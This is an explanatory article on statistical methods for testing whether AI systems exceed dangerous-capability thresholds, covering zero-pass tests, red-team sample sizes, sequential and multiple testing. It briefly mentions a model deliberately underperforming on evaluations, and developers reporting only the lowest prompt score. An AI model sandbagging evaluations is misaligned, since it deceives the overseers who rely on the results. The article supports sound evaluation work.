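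For a dangerous capability, only the upper end matters, because an AI system that makes attackers less effective is not a safety concern. TOST then reduces to a single below-threshold test, with the null hypothesis that the rate or the uplift is at least as high as the level of concern. For any study that claims safety, the equivalence test therefore leads back to the reversed hypotheses.

### More power or reversed hypotheses?

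An evaluator who worries about missing a dangerous system can therefore either keep requiring proof of danger and demand high power, or reverse the hypotheses and require proof of safety. Suppose again that a true rate of 30% is harmless and a rate of 50% is dangerous. In the first approach, the null hypothesis is that the rate is at most 30%, and the evaluator restricts the system only after rejecting that hypothesis. In the second, the null hypothesis is that the rate is at least 50%, and the evaluator releases the system only after rejecting that hypothesis. Both tests use a significance level of 5%.

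| Attempts | Null hypothesis | Restrict the system at | Releases a 50% system | Restricts a 30% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 30% | 10 or more passes | 41.2% | 4.8% |
| 20 | at least 50% | 6 or more passes | 2.1% | 58.4% |
| 67 | at most 30% | 27 or more passes | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 67 | at least 50% | 27 or more passes | 4.3% | 4.7% |

With 67 attempts, testing either null hypothesis gives at least 95% power and leads to the same decision for every possible result. With 20 attempts, 6 to 9 passes lead to release under one null hypothesis and restriction under the other. So the burden of proof matters when the study is too small, and it determines who bears the consequences.

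When attempts are easy to run, a strong argument for reversing the hypotheses is that it gives the developer a reason to run enough of them. A developer that dislikes a 58% chance of having a harmless system restricted can reduce it to 5% by running 47 more attempts. If the null hypothesis were that the system is harmless, requiring 95% power would protect the public equally well, but only if someone enforced the requirement. The reversed test needs no such enforcement, because a small study mainly hurts the developer that ran it.

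The argument is weaker for studies with human participants, where reaching enough power may take hundreds of people and several months. Douglas describes the same problem in toxicology, where a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million. If the level of concern is low and studies stay small, reversed hypotheses would keep almost every model under restriction, including harmless ones. Developers would then learn little from the results, and there would be a serious risk of the loss of trust that Gekker and colleagues warn about. It would be better to decide before such a study what happens if neither claim is proved. The developer might, for example, release the system to a limited group and keep extra safeguards until a larger study is finished.

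## What does it show if no attempt succeeds?

Some thresholds are so low that the evaluator expects to see no passes. Suppose a pass means that an AI system carries out a dangerous task, and the evaluator wants to show that this happens in fewer than 1% of attempts. If the true rate is 0.1%, a few hundred attempts will probably produce no passes. The evaluator needs to know how many attempts without a pass are enough to show that the rate is below 1%.

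### The zero-pass test

This calls for a below-threshold test, whose null hypothesis is that the true rate is at least p₀. The strictest version rejects the null hypothesis, and so clears the system, only if all n attempts are clean. A system with a true rate of p produces n clean attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The threshold is again the worst case, so the test respects the cap on type I errors if

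(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀).

For a threshold of 1% and α = 5%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 attempts. A threshold of 0.5% takes 598 attempts, and a threshold of 0.1% takes 2,995.

Chang (2026) points out in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that this is the ordinary one-sided binomial test with a limit of zero passes. With 299 attempts, the evaluator can't choose a more lenient limit, because allowing even one pass would raise the type I error probability to 20%. With fewer than 299, no result is good enough to clear the system. For example, a system with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce no passes in 100 attempts 37% of the time.

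### The rule of three

We can also find the lowest threshold that n attempts with no passes let us reject. This is the upper confidence bound U, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero passes. It solves (1 − U)ⁿ = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n). When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is close to −ln α / n. For α = 5%, −ln α is 2.996, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, which is called the "rule of three".

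The rule is best known from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026), the 1983 paper stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of an operation with no complications, and gave it for samples larger than 30. In smaller samples the rule is somewhat too cautious. For example, after 20 attempts with no events, it gives a bound of 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

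The 3 in 3/n depends on the guarantee the evaluator wants. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, because it allows an error of only 2.5%. If the evaluator looks for ten kinds of harm in the same n attempts and finds none, a bound that covers all ten at once is ln(10/0.05)/n, or about 5.3/n. Colombi and colleagues start from this correction and derive tighter bounds.

### How often does the test clear a safe system?

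People who quote the figure of 299 attempts seldom mention the test's power. Here it is for a threshold of 1%:

| True pass rate | Probability that 299 attempts are all clean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% |
| 0.5% | 22.3% |
| 0.2% | 55.0% |
| 0.1% | 74.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.1% |

A system whose true rate is half the threshold is safe by the evaluator's own standard, but it passes the test only 22% of the time. Even a system at a tenth of the threshold fails about one evaluation in four. The power reaches 80% only if the true rate is below 0.075%, about a thirteenth of the threshold. These proportions hardly change at other low thresholds, because the power at a true rate p is close to α^(p/p₀).

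Running more attempts lowers the power further if the evaluator still requires zero passes. With 598 attempts, the test clears a system with a true rate of 0.5% only 5% of the time. To gain power, the evaluator has to run more attempts and allow some passes. The next table gives the smallest number of attempts that keeps the type I error probability within 5% at a threshold of 1%.

| Passes allowed | Attempts | Power at 0.5% | Power at 0.1% |
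|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22.3% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 473 | 31.5% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 628 | 39.2% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57.3% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99.9% |

If the evaluator expects a true rate near 0.1%, allowing one pass rather than none is worthwhile. It takes 58% more attempts but reduces the probability of wrongly holding the system back from 26% to 8%. If the true rate may be as high as 0.5%, the evaluator needs nearly 2,000 attempts to reach 80% power.

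The evaluator has to choose a row before testing starts. Planning 299 attempts and extending the test to 473 if exactly one passes raises the type I error probability to 7.6%.

A system that passes once in 473 attempts has done something dangerous, but the test still clears it because the observed rate of 0.2% is well below the threshold. If a single pass is unacceptable, the evaluator is asking whether the system can do the task at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates this question from the question of how often the system passes. A harmful output that others can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable of it, but a clean record is almost no evidence that the model could never produce one.

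### Rates too small to test

The required number of attempts is inversely proportional to the threshold, so it becomes impractically large for very small thresholds. For example, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. This requirement is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But the rule of three also applies to failures per hour, and it implies three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

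*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. A test that stopped at the first failure would also have low power. In the paper's example, where the null hypothesis is that the system is reliable, waiting for a second failure reduces the type II error probability from over 50% to about 10%.

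Both papers discuss ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini use failure data from a command and control system to show why this becomes slow. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

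Another idea is to run several separately written versions of a program and let them vote. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can verify independence at such low rates. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a tester would need over 1,000 years for a reasonable chance of seeing one. Researchers can check independence at higher failure rates, and there the evidence has gone against it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

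Littlewood and Strigini concluded that there was no way to validate ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software, even by combining several kinds of evidence. AI evaluators usually work with much higher rates, and many of their attempts cost little. But the calculation is the same, so ordinary testing cannot rule out a capability that would be catastrophic at one success in a million attempts.

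### How strong is the evidence from a clean record?

Kaur applies the same arithmetic to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The paper compares an unacceptable harm rate with an acceptable one, usually half as high, and asks how much more probable a clean record is under the acceptable rate. If the unacceptable rate is p_u and the acceptable rate is p_s, the likelihood ratio is

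[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

If the unacceptable rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a clean record of no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is only 1.3 times as probable under the acceptable rate, so it is weak evidence for that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean record is 14 times as probable under the acceptable rate. Even one harmful output in 520 would favour 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about seven, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five.

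Capping the type I error addresses a different question. The ratio's numerator is the type I error probability of the zero-pass test at p_u, and its denominator is the test's power at p_s. Capping the numerator at 5% does not fix the ratio. If 299 attempts all fail, the test rejects a pass rate of 1% at the 5% level, but that record is only 4.5 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Kaur's ratio requires a second rate, which the cap does not, and it measures how far a record with no passes should shift someone's odds between the two rates.

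Kaur gives these numbers of attempts for each standard:

| What the evaluator requires of a clean record | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I error probability at most 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 10 times as probable at half the rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times as probable at half the rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. But before adopting it, the regulator should check how often an acceptable model would produce a clean record. With 915 attempts, a model with a true rate of 0.5% would do so only 1% of the time. A clean record would be very strong evidence, but the test would have very little power. As before, the remedy is to allow some passes.

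Kaur also audits eight evaluation suites for the risk of what Kaur calls "false certification", a clean record from a model that has the stated harm rate. At a harm rate of 1%, keeping that risk below 5% takes 299 prompts, and seven of the suites have that many. At 0.1%, none is large enough. A model with that rate would produce a clean record 73% of the time on StrongREJECT (313 prompts), 59% on AdvBench (520 prompts) and 12% on the largest suite (2,100 questions). Comparing two models takes even more prompts, about 3,679 for each model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power.

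The audit is useful mainly as a check on sample sizes, because its harm rates are assumptions and only the number of prompts differs between suites in the calculations. Kaur acknowledges that two of the eight suites don't measure harmful output. One measures how often a model refuses safe requests, and the other is a multiple-choice test. The figures also treat prompts as independent, which overstates how informative a suite is if many of its prompts are variations on a few templates.

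If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent attempts, a clean record can't double the odds in favour of the acceptable rate once the harm rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence for such cases, much as the software engineers did, but also points to more effective testing. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign is then nine times as probable for a safe model, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the harm rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%. To estimate the 90%, the evaluator has to try the campaign on a model known to have the capability, and that estimate won't apply to the tested model if it deliberately underperforms.

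### From one attempt to many

A threshold of 1% per attempt may be much too high if an attacker can keep trying. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for cyber capabilities, describes a challenge that a model solved in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so one success cost about $224 on average, which many attackers could afford.

If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. An evaluator who will tolerate a probability of at most T must therefore use a per-attempt threshold of

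p₀ = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/m).

A 1% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts corresponds to a threshold of about 0.01% per attempt. Showing at the 5% level that the true rate is below this threshold takes 29,808 attempts with no successes. This is about 100 times the 299 attempts needed for a threshold of 1%, because the evaluator is in effect testing 299 campaigns of 100 attempts each. The test would cost about $114,000 at $3.81 per run, or about $1.2 million at $40.18 per run, the cost of another challenge in Irregular's article.

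With only 299 clean attempts, the upper bound on the true rate is just under 1%, and an attacker with 100 attempts could still have a 63% chance of success. This is a worst case, so using it as a forecast would be a mistake. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over pass rates would put the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts at 25%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, the chance would be 13%.

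*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express no information can lead to conflicting conclusions, and that a cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions when someone uses it in a further calculation. It recommends a prior that uses whatever is already known. That is good advice for someone making their own decision, but less helpful when a developer and a regulator disagree about what is already known.

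Irregular treats a challenge that a model has never solved as a likely limit of its capability, and asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Reporting the spending is sensible, but a rise in the observed rate from 0% to 1% can easily be luck. A model with a true success rate of 1% will fail all of 100 runs more than a third of the time.

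### Tasks with several steps

If a dangerous task has several steps that must all succeed, an evaluator can test each step separately and may need far fewer attempts. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues divided tasks into milestones and ran an AI agent ten times on each milestone, starting from a state prepared for it. On one task with four milestones, two of Google's Gemini models each failed all 40 runs. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what such a record would show about an agent that can make many attempts.

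If the type I error probability is capped at 2.5%, 40 failures cannot rule out a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, because 0.912⁴⁰ is about 0.025. An agent with these rates would get through all four milestones in a row with probability 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. No other combination of rates consistent with the failures gives a higher probability. To establish the same bound by running the whole task from the start, the evaluator would need about 61,000 clean runs.

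Next, we calculate how many attempts the agent can make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a run can end at B − 3 different points, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) · 0.088⁴. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit falls to 10 attempts.

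The gap is much wider in larger campaigns. Suppose the agent can make a million attempts and its chance of completing a four-milestone task must be at most 0.01%. About 1,200 clean runs are enough if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but about 16 million are necessary if it keeps its progress. An evaluator therefore has to know whether the agent keeps its progress before drawing any conclusion from the record.

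These results also depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent is no more likely to pass the next milestone in a real campaign than from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. This cannot be checked from the test runs. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its failures, or if an earlier action makes a later step easier. The model also excludes any other route to the goal. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

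The calculation is wrong if the steps' outcomes share a cause. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns the user happens to find a prompt that makes every step succeed, and that in the rest every step fails. If each test run starts a fresh campaign, the success rate at each milestone is still 8.8%. But the agent now completes the whole task within four attempts in 8.8% of campaigns, instead of about 1 in 16,600.

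The aircraft engineers faced the same difficulty when they multiplied the failure rates of separate program versions. Multiplying small probabilities saves a lot of testing, but only if success at one step does not make success at the next more likely. An evaluator could check part of this by comparing runs from prepared states with runs from states the agent reached by itself. But an agent that almost never gets past the first milestone reaches very few such states.

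## May one stop early or test several thresholds at once?

The tests so far answer a single question using a number of attempts fixed in advance. But evaluators often look at the results while attempts are still running, or test a system for several capabilities at once. Both practices can raise the probability of at least one type I error above the significance level, because each extra look or test is another chance to reject a true null hypothesis by luck.

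### Checking after every attempt

Suppose an evaluator allows up to 20 attempts against a threshold of 50%, but runs the 5% test after every attempt and stops as soon as it rejects. Five passes in five attempts are enough to reject, as are seven in eight or nine in 11. A system with a true rate of exactly 50% has a 5.1% chance of a false rejection by the eighth attempt, already above the 5% cap. By the 20th attempt the chance is 9.9%, nearly five times the 2.07% for a single test after all 20.

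The extra errors come from lucky streaks that later attempts would have offset. A system might pass its first five attempts and only five of the next 15. The fixed test would not reject with 10 passes in 20, but an evaluator who stopped after the first five would have rejected without seeing the other 15.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how fast the error grows if a researcher repeats a two-sided 5% test as data come in. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, gives their figures for testing after every observation:

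| Number of looks | False rejections, pass-fail data | False rejections, normally distributed data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

Pass-fail data give lower figures because most of the individual tests have a size well below 5%. A two-sided test cannot reject in the first five attempts. The figures for normal data are a better guide when each look adds a large batch of attempts. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, gives an error of 14.2% for five equally spaced looks and 53.0% for 1,000. An evaluator willing to continue forever will eventually reject any null hypothesis, even a true one.

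### Stopping when the verdict is certain

Checking results during the test is harmless if the evaluator stops only when the remaining attempts cannot change the verdict. The fixed test with 37 attempts rejects a threshold of 50% at 24 or more passes. Once the system has 24 passes, the test is certain to reject, and once it has 14 failures, the test cannot reject. An evaluator who stops at either point reaches the same decision as one who runs all 37 attempts, but needs about 28 attempts on average if the true rate is 50% and 33 if it is 70%.

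The zero-pass test gains more from stopping early. With a threshold of 1%, it requires 299 attempts without a pass, so the evaluator can stop at the first pass. A formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Average sample number* gives the average number of attempts as (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p, where p is the true pass rate and n is the maximum number of attempts. This is 20 for a system with a true rate of 5% and 95 for one at exactly 1%.

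Early stopping distorts the observed pass rate, even when it leaves the verdict unchanged. Koyama's lecture notes, *Two-stage designs*, describe a test with a threshold of 10% that rejects at eight passes in 40 attempts. If the eighth pass comes on attempt 32, the evaluator stops and reports 8/32, or 25%. Such estimates are too high on average, because the test continues long enough for later attempts to offset an unlucky start but ends early after a lucky one. An evaluator who stops early therefore needs an estimate that takes the stopping rule into account.

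### A stricter level at each look

An evaluator who wants the option of rejecting early can lower the level of each test so that the total error stays within the cap. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe McPherson's two-page note, which made this idea accessible to doctors. McPherson showed that ten looks at the 5% level raise the error to nearly 20%, and that testing at 1.07% each time brings it back to 5%. He also insisted that researchers write the number and timing of the looks into the trial protocol.

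The levels need not be equal. With three looks, Pocock's method tests at 2.2% each time, whereas the O'Brien-Fleming method uses about 0.05%, 1.4% and 4.5%. The O'Brien-Fleming method rarely stops at the first look, but its final test is almost as powerful as an ordinary one. *Sequential Analysis* also describes alpha-spending functions, which let researchers change the number and timing of looks during the study. They still can't use the results to decide when to look, because that can raise the error again.

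These methods need a larger maximum sample than a fixed test to reach the same power. In one of the chapter's examples, Pocock's method with two looks and 90% power raises the maximum by 10%. The average sample is 22% smaller than in a fixed test if the effect is as large as planned, but 8% larger if there is no effect. The published levels assume a normal distribution, so an evaluator with few attempts should check the total error with exact binomial probabilities.

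### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald devised a test with no fixed sample size, in which one checks the results after every attempt. The US authorities kept it secret because it saved so much testing. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) made it public.

The sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, compares two specified pass rates, here p₀ = 50% and p₁ = 70%. The evaluator tracks the likelihood ratio from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Taking natural logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each pass adds 0.336 to a running total and each failure subtracts 0.511.

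For α = 5% and a power of 80% (so β = 20%), the rule after each attempt is

- reject the null hypothesis if the total is at least ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77
- stop without rejecting if the total is at most ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56
- otherwise run another attempt.

Nine passes in a row bring the total to 3.03, so the evaluator rejects. Four failures in a row bring it to −2.04, so the evaluator stops without rejecting. Each failure offsets about one and a half passes.

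The upper limit comes from comparing the probability of rejection at true rates of 70% and 50%. Each sequence of attempts that ends in a rejection is at least 16 times as probable at 70% as at 50%, because e^2.77 is 16. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences gives the power at 70% and the type I error probability at 50%, so the power is at least 16 times the type I error probability. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives this inequality and a matching one for the lower limit.

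Wald treated both inequalities as equalities, which would be correct if the total always landed exactly on a limit. The total usually overshoots a little, as with the nine passes. Overshoot tends to make the error probabilities smaller than planned, but the inequality guarantees only that the type I error probability is at most 1/16, or 6.25%.

The same approximation gives the average number of attempts. If the true rate is 50%, the test ends at 2.77 with probability 5% and at −1.56 with probability 95%, so the average final total is −1.34. Each attempt changes the total by −0.087 on average, so the test takes about 15 attempts on average (−1.34/−0.087). If the true rate is 70%, the average final total is 1.91 and the average change is 0.082, so the test takes about 23 attempts. The real averages are somewhat higher because of the overshoot, but still well below the 37 attempts of the fixed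 test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) report savings of up to 40% for tests of AI capabilities in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that, at either named rate, no test with error probabilities as small as the SPRT's needs fewer attempts on average. The result doesn't cover the rates in between. At a true rate of 60%, each attempt changes the total very little on average. By Wald's approximation, the SPRT then takes about 25 attempts on average and rejects about 35% of the time.

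With stricter error limits, the SPRT can take longer than the fixed test at such rates. If both error probabilities are 0.1%, it needs about 276 attempts on average at a true rate of 60%, while a fixed test needs about 220. Individual runs can also be very long. After 60 passes in 100 attempts, the total can still be at −0.25 and the test undecided. So an evaluator with a limited budget has to set a maximum number of attempts. Treating a test that is undecided at that point as a failure to reject keeps the type I error within its limit but reduces the power.

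### Two stages in cancer trials

Doctors can't easily check the results after every patient, because a tumour may take weeks to respond and several hospitals may be enrolling patients at once. Simon (1989), in *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials*, therefore allowed one check partway through. If too few patients have responded by then, the trial ends and the researchers drop the drug. Otherwise the trial continues to its full size.

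Simon searched all possible two-stage plans with exact binomial probabilities. For a threshold of 50%, p₁ = 70%, α = 5% and 80% power, he lists two plans:

- The "optimal" plan has the smallest average size when the true rate is at the threshold. It begins with 15 attempts and stops if there are eight or fewer passes. Otherwise it continues to 43 attempts and rejects at 27 or more passes.
- The "minimax" plan has the smallest maximum size. It begins with 23 attempts and stops if there are 12 or fewer passes. Otherwise it continues to 37 attempts and rejects at 24 or more.

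Here is how they compare with the other tests. The SPRT figures are Wald's approximations.

| Test | Maximum attempts | Average at 50% | Average at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Fixed, stopped when the verdict is certain | 37 | 28 | 33 |
| Simon's minimax plan | 37 | 28 | 36 |
| Simon's optimal plan | 43 | 24 | 39 |
| SPRT | no limit | 15 | 23 |

Both plans let the researchers stop early only for failure, so the savings occur mainly at 50%. Simon chose this rule for an ethical reason. Patients should not keep receiving a drug that doesn't work, but if a drug does work, researchers usually want to treat more patients and learn more about it. Someone evaluating an AI has no patients to protect and might prefer to stop early for either success or failure.

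Stopping early for poor results can't increase the type I error probability, because it only removes rejections. The minimax plan has the same final critical value as the fixed test with 37 attempts, and still achieves 80% power. The optimal plan has a lower critical value, which is acceptable only because the early stop removes some rejections. Without the early stop, rejecting at 27 or more passes in 43 attempts would have a type I error probability of about 6%. A researcher who adopts this plan but continues after eight passes in the first 15 attempts therefore exceeds the cap on the type I error probability.

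The p-value must also account for the stopping plan. In an example from Koyama's notes, a trial with a threshold of 10% stops if at most one of the first ten patients responds. Otherwise it continues to 29 patients in total and rejects if at least six respond. With exactly six responses, the ordinary binomial p-value is 0.064, which seems to contradict the rejection. Leaving out the outcomes that the early stop makes impossible gives the correct p-value of 0.047.

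Simon warned that a very small first stage can mislead if patients vary a lot and the earliest ones are not representative. The same problem would arise in AI evaluation if someone ran the easiest tasks first, so evaluators who plan to stop early should randomize the task order.

### Tests that allow any stopping rule

All of these methods require the evaluator to follow a plan. Wald's test no longer requires one if the evaluator drops the lower limit and rejects only when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% level.

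Every sequence of results that brings the ratio to 20 is at least 20 times as probable at a true rate of 70% as at 50%. The total probability of these sequences at 70% can't exceed 1, so if the true rate is 50%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, even in an endless series of attempts. This limit still holds if the evaluator stops for any reason, resumes the next day, or extends the test because the results look promising.

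We can also think of the ratio as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on passes. Each pass multiplies the money by 1.4 and each failure multiplies it by 0.6, so the gambler breaks even on average if the true rate is 50% and loses on average if it is lower. Turning $1 into $20 is therefore strong evidence that the rate is above 50%. The ratio is an example of an e-value, which is any quantity that can't be negative and has an average of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

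The sequential test has less power than the fixed test for the same number of attempts. If the true rate is 70%, the ratio reaches 20 within 37 attempts 64% of the time, whereas the fixed test rejects 81% of the time. But an evaluator whose ratio has not reached 20 after 37 attempts can keep going, which the fixed test does not allow.

The evaluator can also split the dollar among bets on several alternatives, such as 55%, 60% and 70%, and the total is still an e-value. This helps when the true rate is above 50% but well below 70%, where a bet on 70% alone tends to lose money.

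Inverting these tests gives a confidence sequence, which provides an interval after every attempt. With at least 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true rate. If the evaluator spreads the bets evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%, the interval after 14 passes in 20 attempts is 37% to 92%. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval is 46% to 88%, but its guarantee applies only if the evaluator fixed the number of attempts in advance. The extra width is not worthwhile for an evaluator who can commit to a plan. A confidence sequence makes more sense for monitoring with no planned end, or when readers cannot check that the evaluator kept to the plan.

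### Several capabilities at once

Suppose an evaluator tests a system for ten dangerous capabilities, each with its own threshold. Whether the significance level needs a correction depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

An evaluator might run ten above-threshold tests and claim that at least one capability exceeds its threshold if any test rejects. If the tests are independent, each has a size of 5%, and every true rate is exactly at its threshold, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Multiple significance tests*, a note in a medical journal, gives the chance for 20 tests as 64%.

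The Bonferroni correction sets the significance level of each of the ten tests to α/10, or 0.5%. The probability that at least one of several events occurs can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of at least one false rejection is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Each test then needs more attempts. With a threshold of 50% and p₁ = 70%, the sample size formula gives 71 attempts per capability, compared with 37 for a single test at the 5% level.

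The other possible claim is that all ten capabilities are below their thresholds. The evaluator runs a below-threshold test for each capability and makes the claim only if all ten tests reject. This needs no correction for multiple testing. If the claim is false, at least one capability is at or above its threshold, and the evaluator can make the claim only if the test for that capability commits a type I error. This has a probability of at most 5%, whatever happens in the other nine tests. The procedure is called an intersection-union test, and the two one-sided tests for equivalence rely on the same argument.

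The difficulty here is low power. If all ten capabilities are safely below their thresholds and each test has 80% power, ten independent tests all reject with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the evaluator would fail to clear a safe system about nine times out of ten. To clear it 80% of the time, each test needs about 97.8% power. For thresholds of 50% and true rates of 30%, that takes about 77 attempts per capability, slightly more than the number the Bonferroni correction required for the opposite claim.

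The exemption from correction covers only the joint claim, as when the system is released only if all ten tests reject. If the evaluator instead publishes a list of the capabilities that tested below their thresholds, and readers will use it one entry at a time, the tests need a correction. Without one, the list wrongly includes at least one capability up to 40% of the time when all ten true rates are exactly at their thresholds.

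### Choosing the best prompt

Evaluators often try several prompts and report the one that worked best. Suppose they try ten prompts, with 20 independent attempts each, and the true pass rate is 50% for every prompt. A single prompt reaches the critical value of 15 passes only 2.07% of the time, but the best of the ten reaches it 19% of the time, because the evaluator has in effect run ten tests and reported only one. The same problem arises when someone repeats an entire evaluation and keeps the best run, or compares checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and tests the one with the highest score.

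An evaluator can safely use the highest score among several prompts to claim that a pass rate is below a threshold. If the highest of ten scores is five or fewer passes in 20, so are the other nine, and the evaluator has carried out an intersection-union test. For a dangerous capability, this supports the claim that the true rate is below 50% with every prompt tried. Reporting only the lowest score makes a false claim more likely. If the true rate is 50% with all ten prompts, the lowest score is five or fewer 19% of the time, and a developer who reports only that score would then wrongly claim that the system is below the threshold.

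The evaluator can apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of prompts, or use one set of attempts to choose a prompt and a fresh set to test it. The second method keeps the ordinary critical value because the fresh attempts were not used to choose the prompt. With ten prompts it also usually takes fewer attempts, since a short first round can find a good prompt and only that one needs the full number. If the first round picks a mediocre prompt, the test loses power but the type I error stays within the cap.

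## What if attempts are dependent or the grader makes mistakes?

Suppose a system always passes 10 of an evaluator's 20 tasks and always fails the other 10. Every run through the 20 tasks then gives 10 passes. The binomial model, which assumes independent attempts with the same chance of passing, puts the standard deviation of the observed rate at 11.2 percentage points. Whether this figure is wrong depends on which rate the evaluator wants to test.

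### These tasks, or tasks like them?

If the evaluator wants the system's average pass rate on these 20 tasks, the result is 50% every time, so the binomial variance is much too large. But if the evaluator drew the 20 tasks at random from a large pool, half of which the system always passes, another draw might contain 8 or 13 tasks that it passes. The number of passes then follows the binomial distribution exactly, and the standard error of 11.2 percentage points is correct.

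NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the institute's 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because comparing generalized accuracy also requires allowing for the choice of questions.

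Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, suggests targeting the fixed tasks when reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a particular item bank, and targeting the wider population when the problems stand in for other tasks. Most threshold tests for dangerous capabilities are of the second kind, since a decision maker who asks whether a system can write malware rarely cares about 20 particular programs.

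### Fixed tasks with unequal pass rates

For fixed tasks, the binomial test turns out to be safe even though its assumption of equal pass rates is false. Suppose each of n attempts is independent and attempt i has its own pass rate pᵢ, with an average of p̄. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson Binomial Distribution*, give the variance of the number of passes as

n · p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (pᵢ − p̄)².

The first term is the binomial variance. The second is never negative, so unequal rates can only reduce the variance.

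A smaller variance alone doesn't guarantee a smaller probability of an extreme result, but Hoeffding (1956) proved in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* that the probability of landing in any range that contains the average count is lowest when all the pass rates are equal. Tang and Tang state the consequence for each tail. The probability of reaching a cutoff at least one pass above the average count is at most the binomial probability, and the same holds for falling to a cutoff at least one pass below it.

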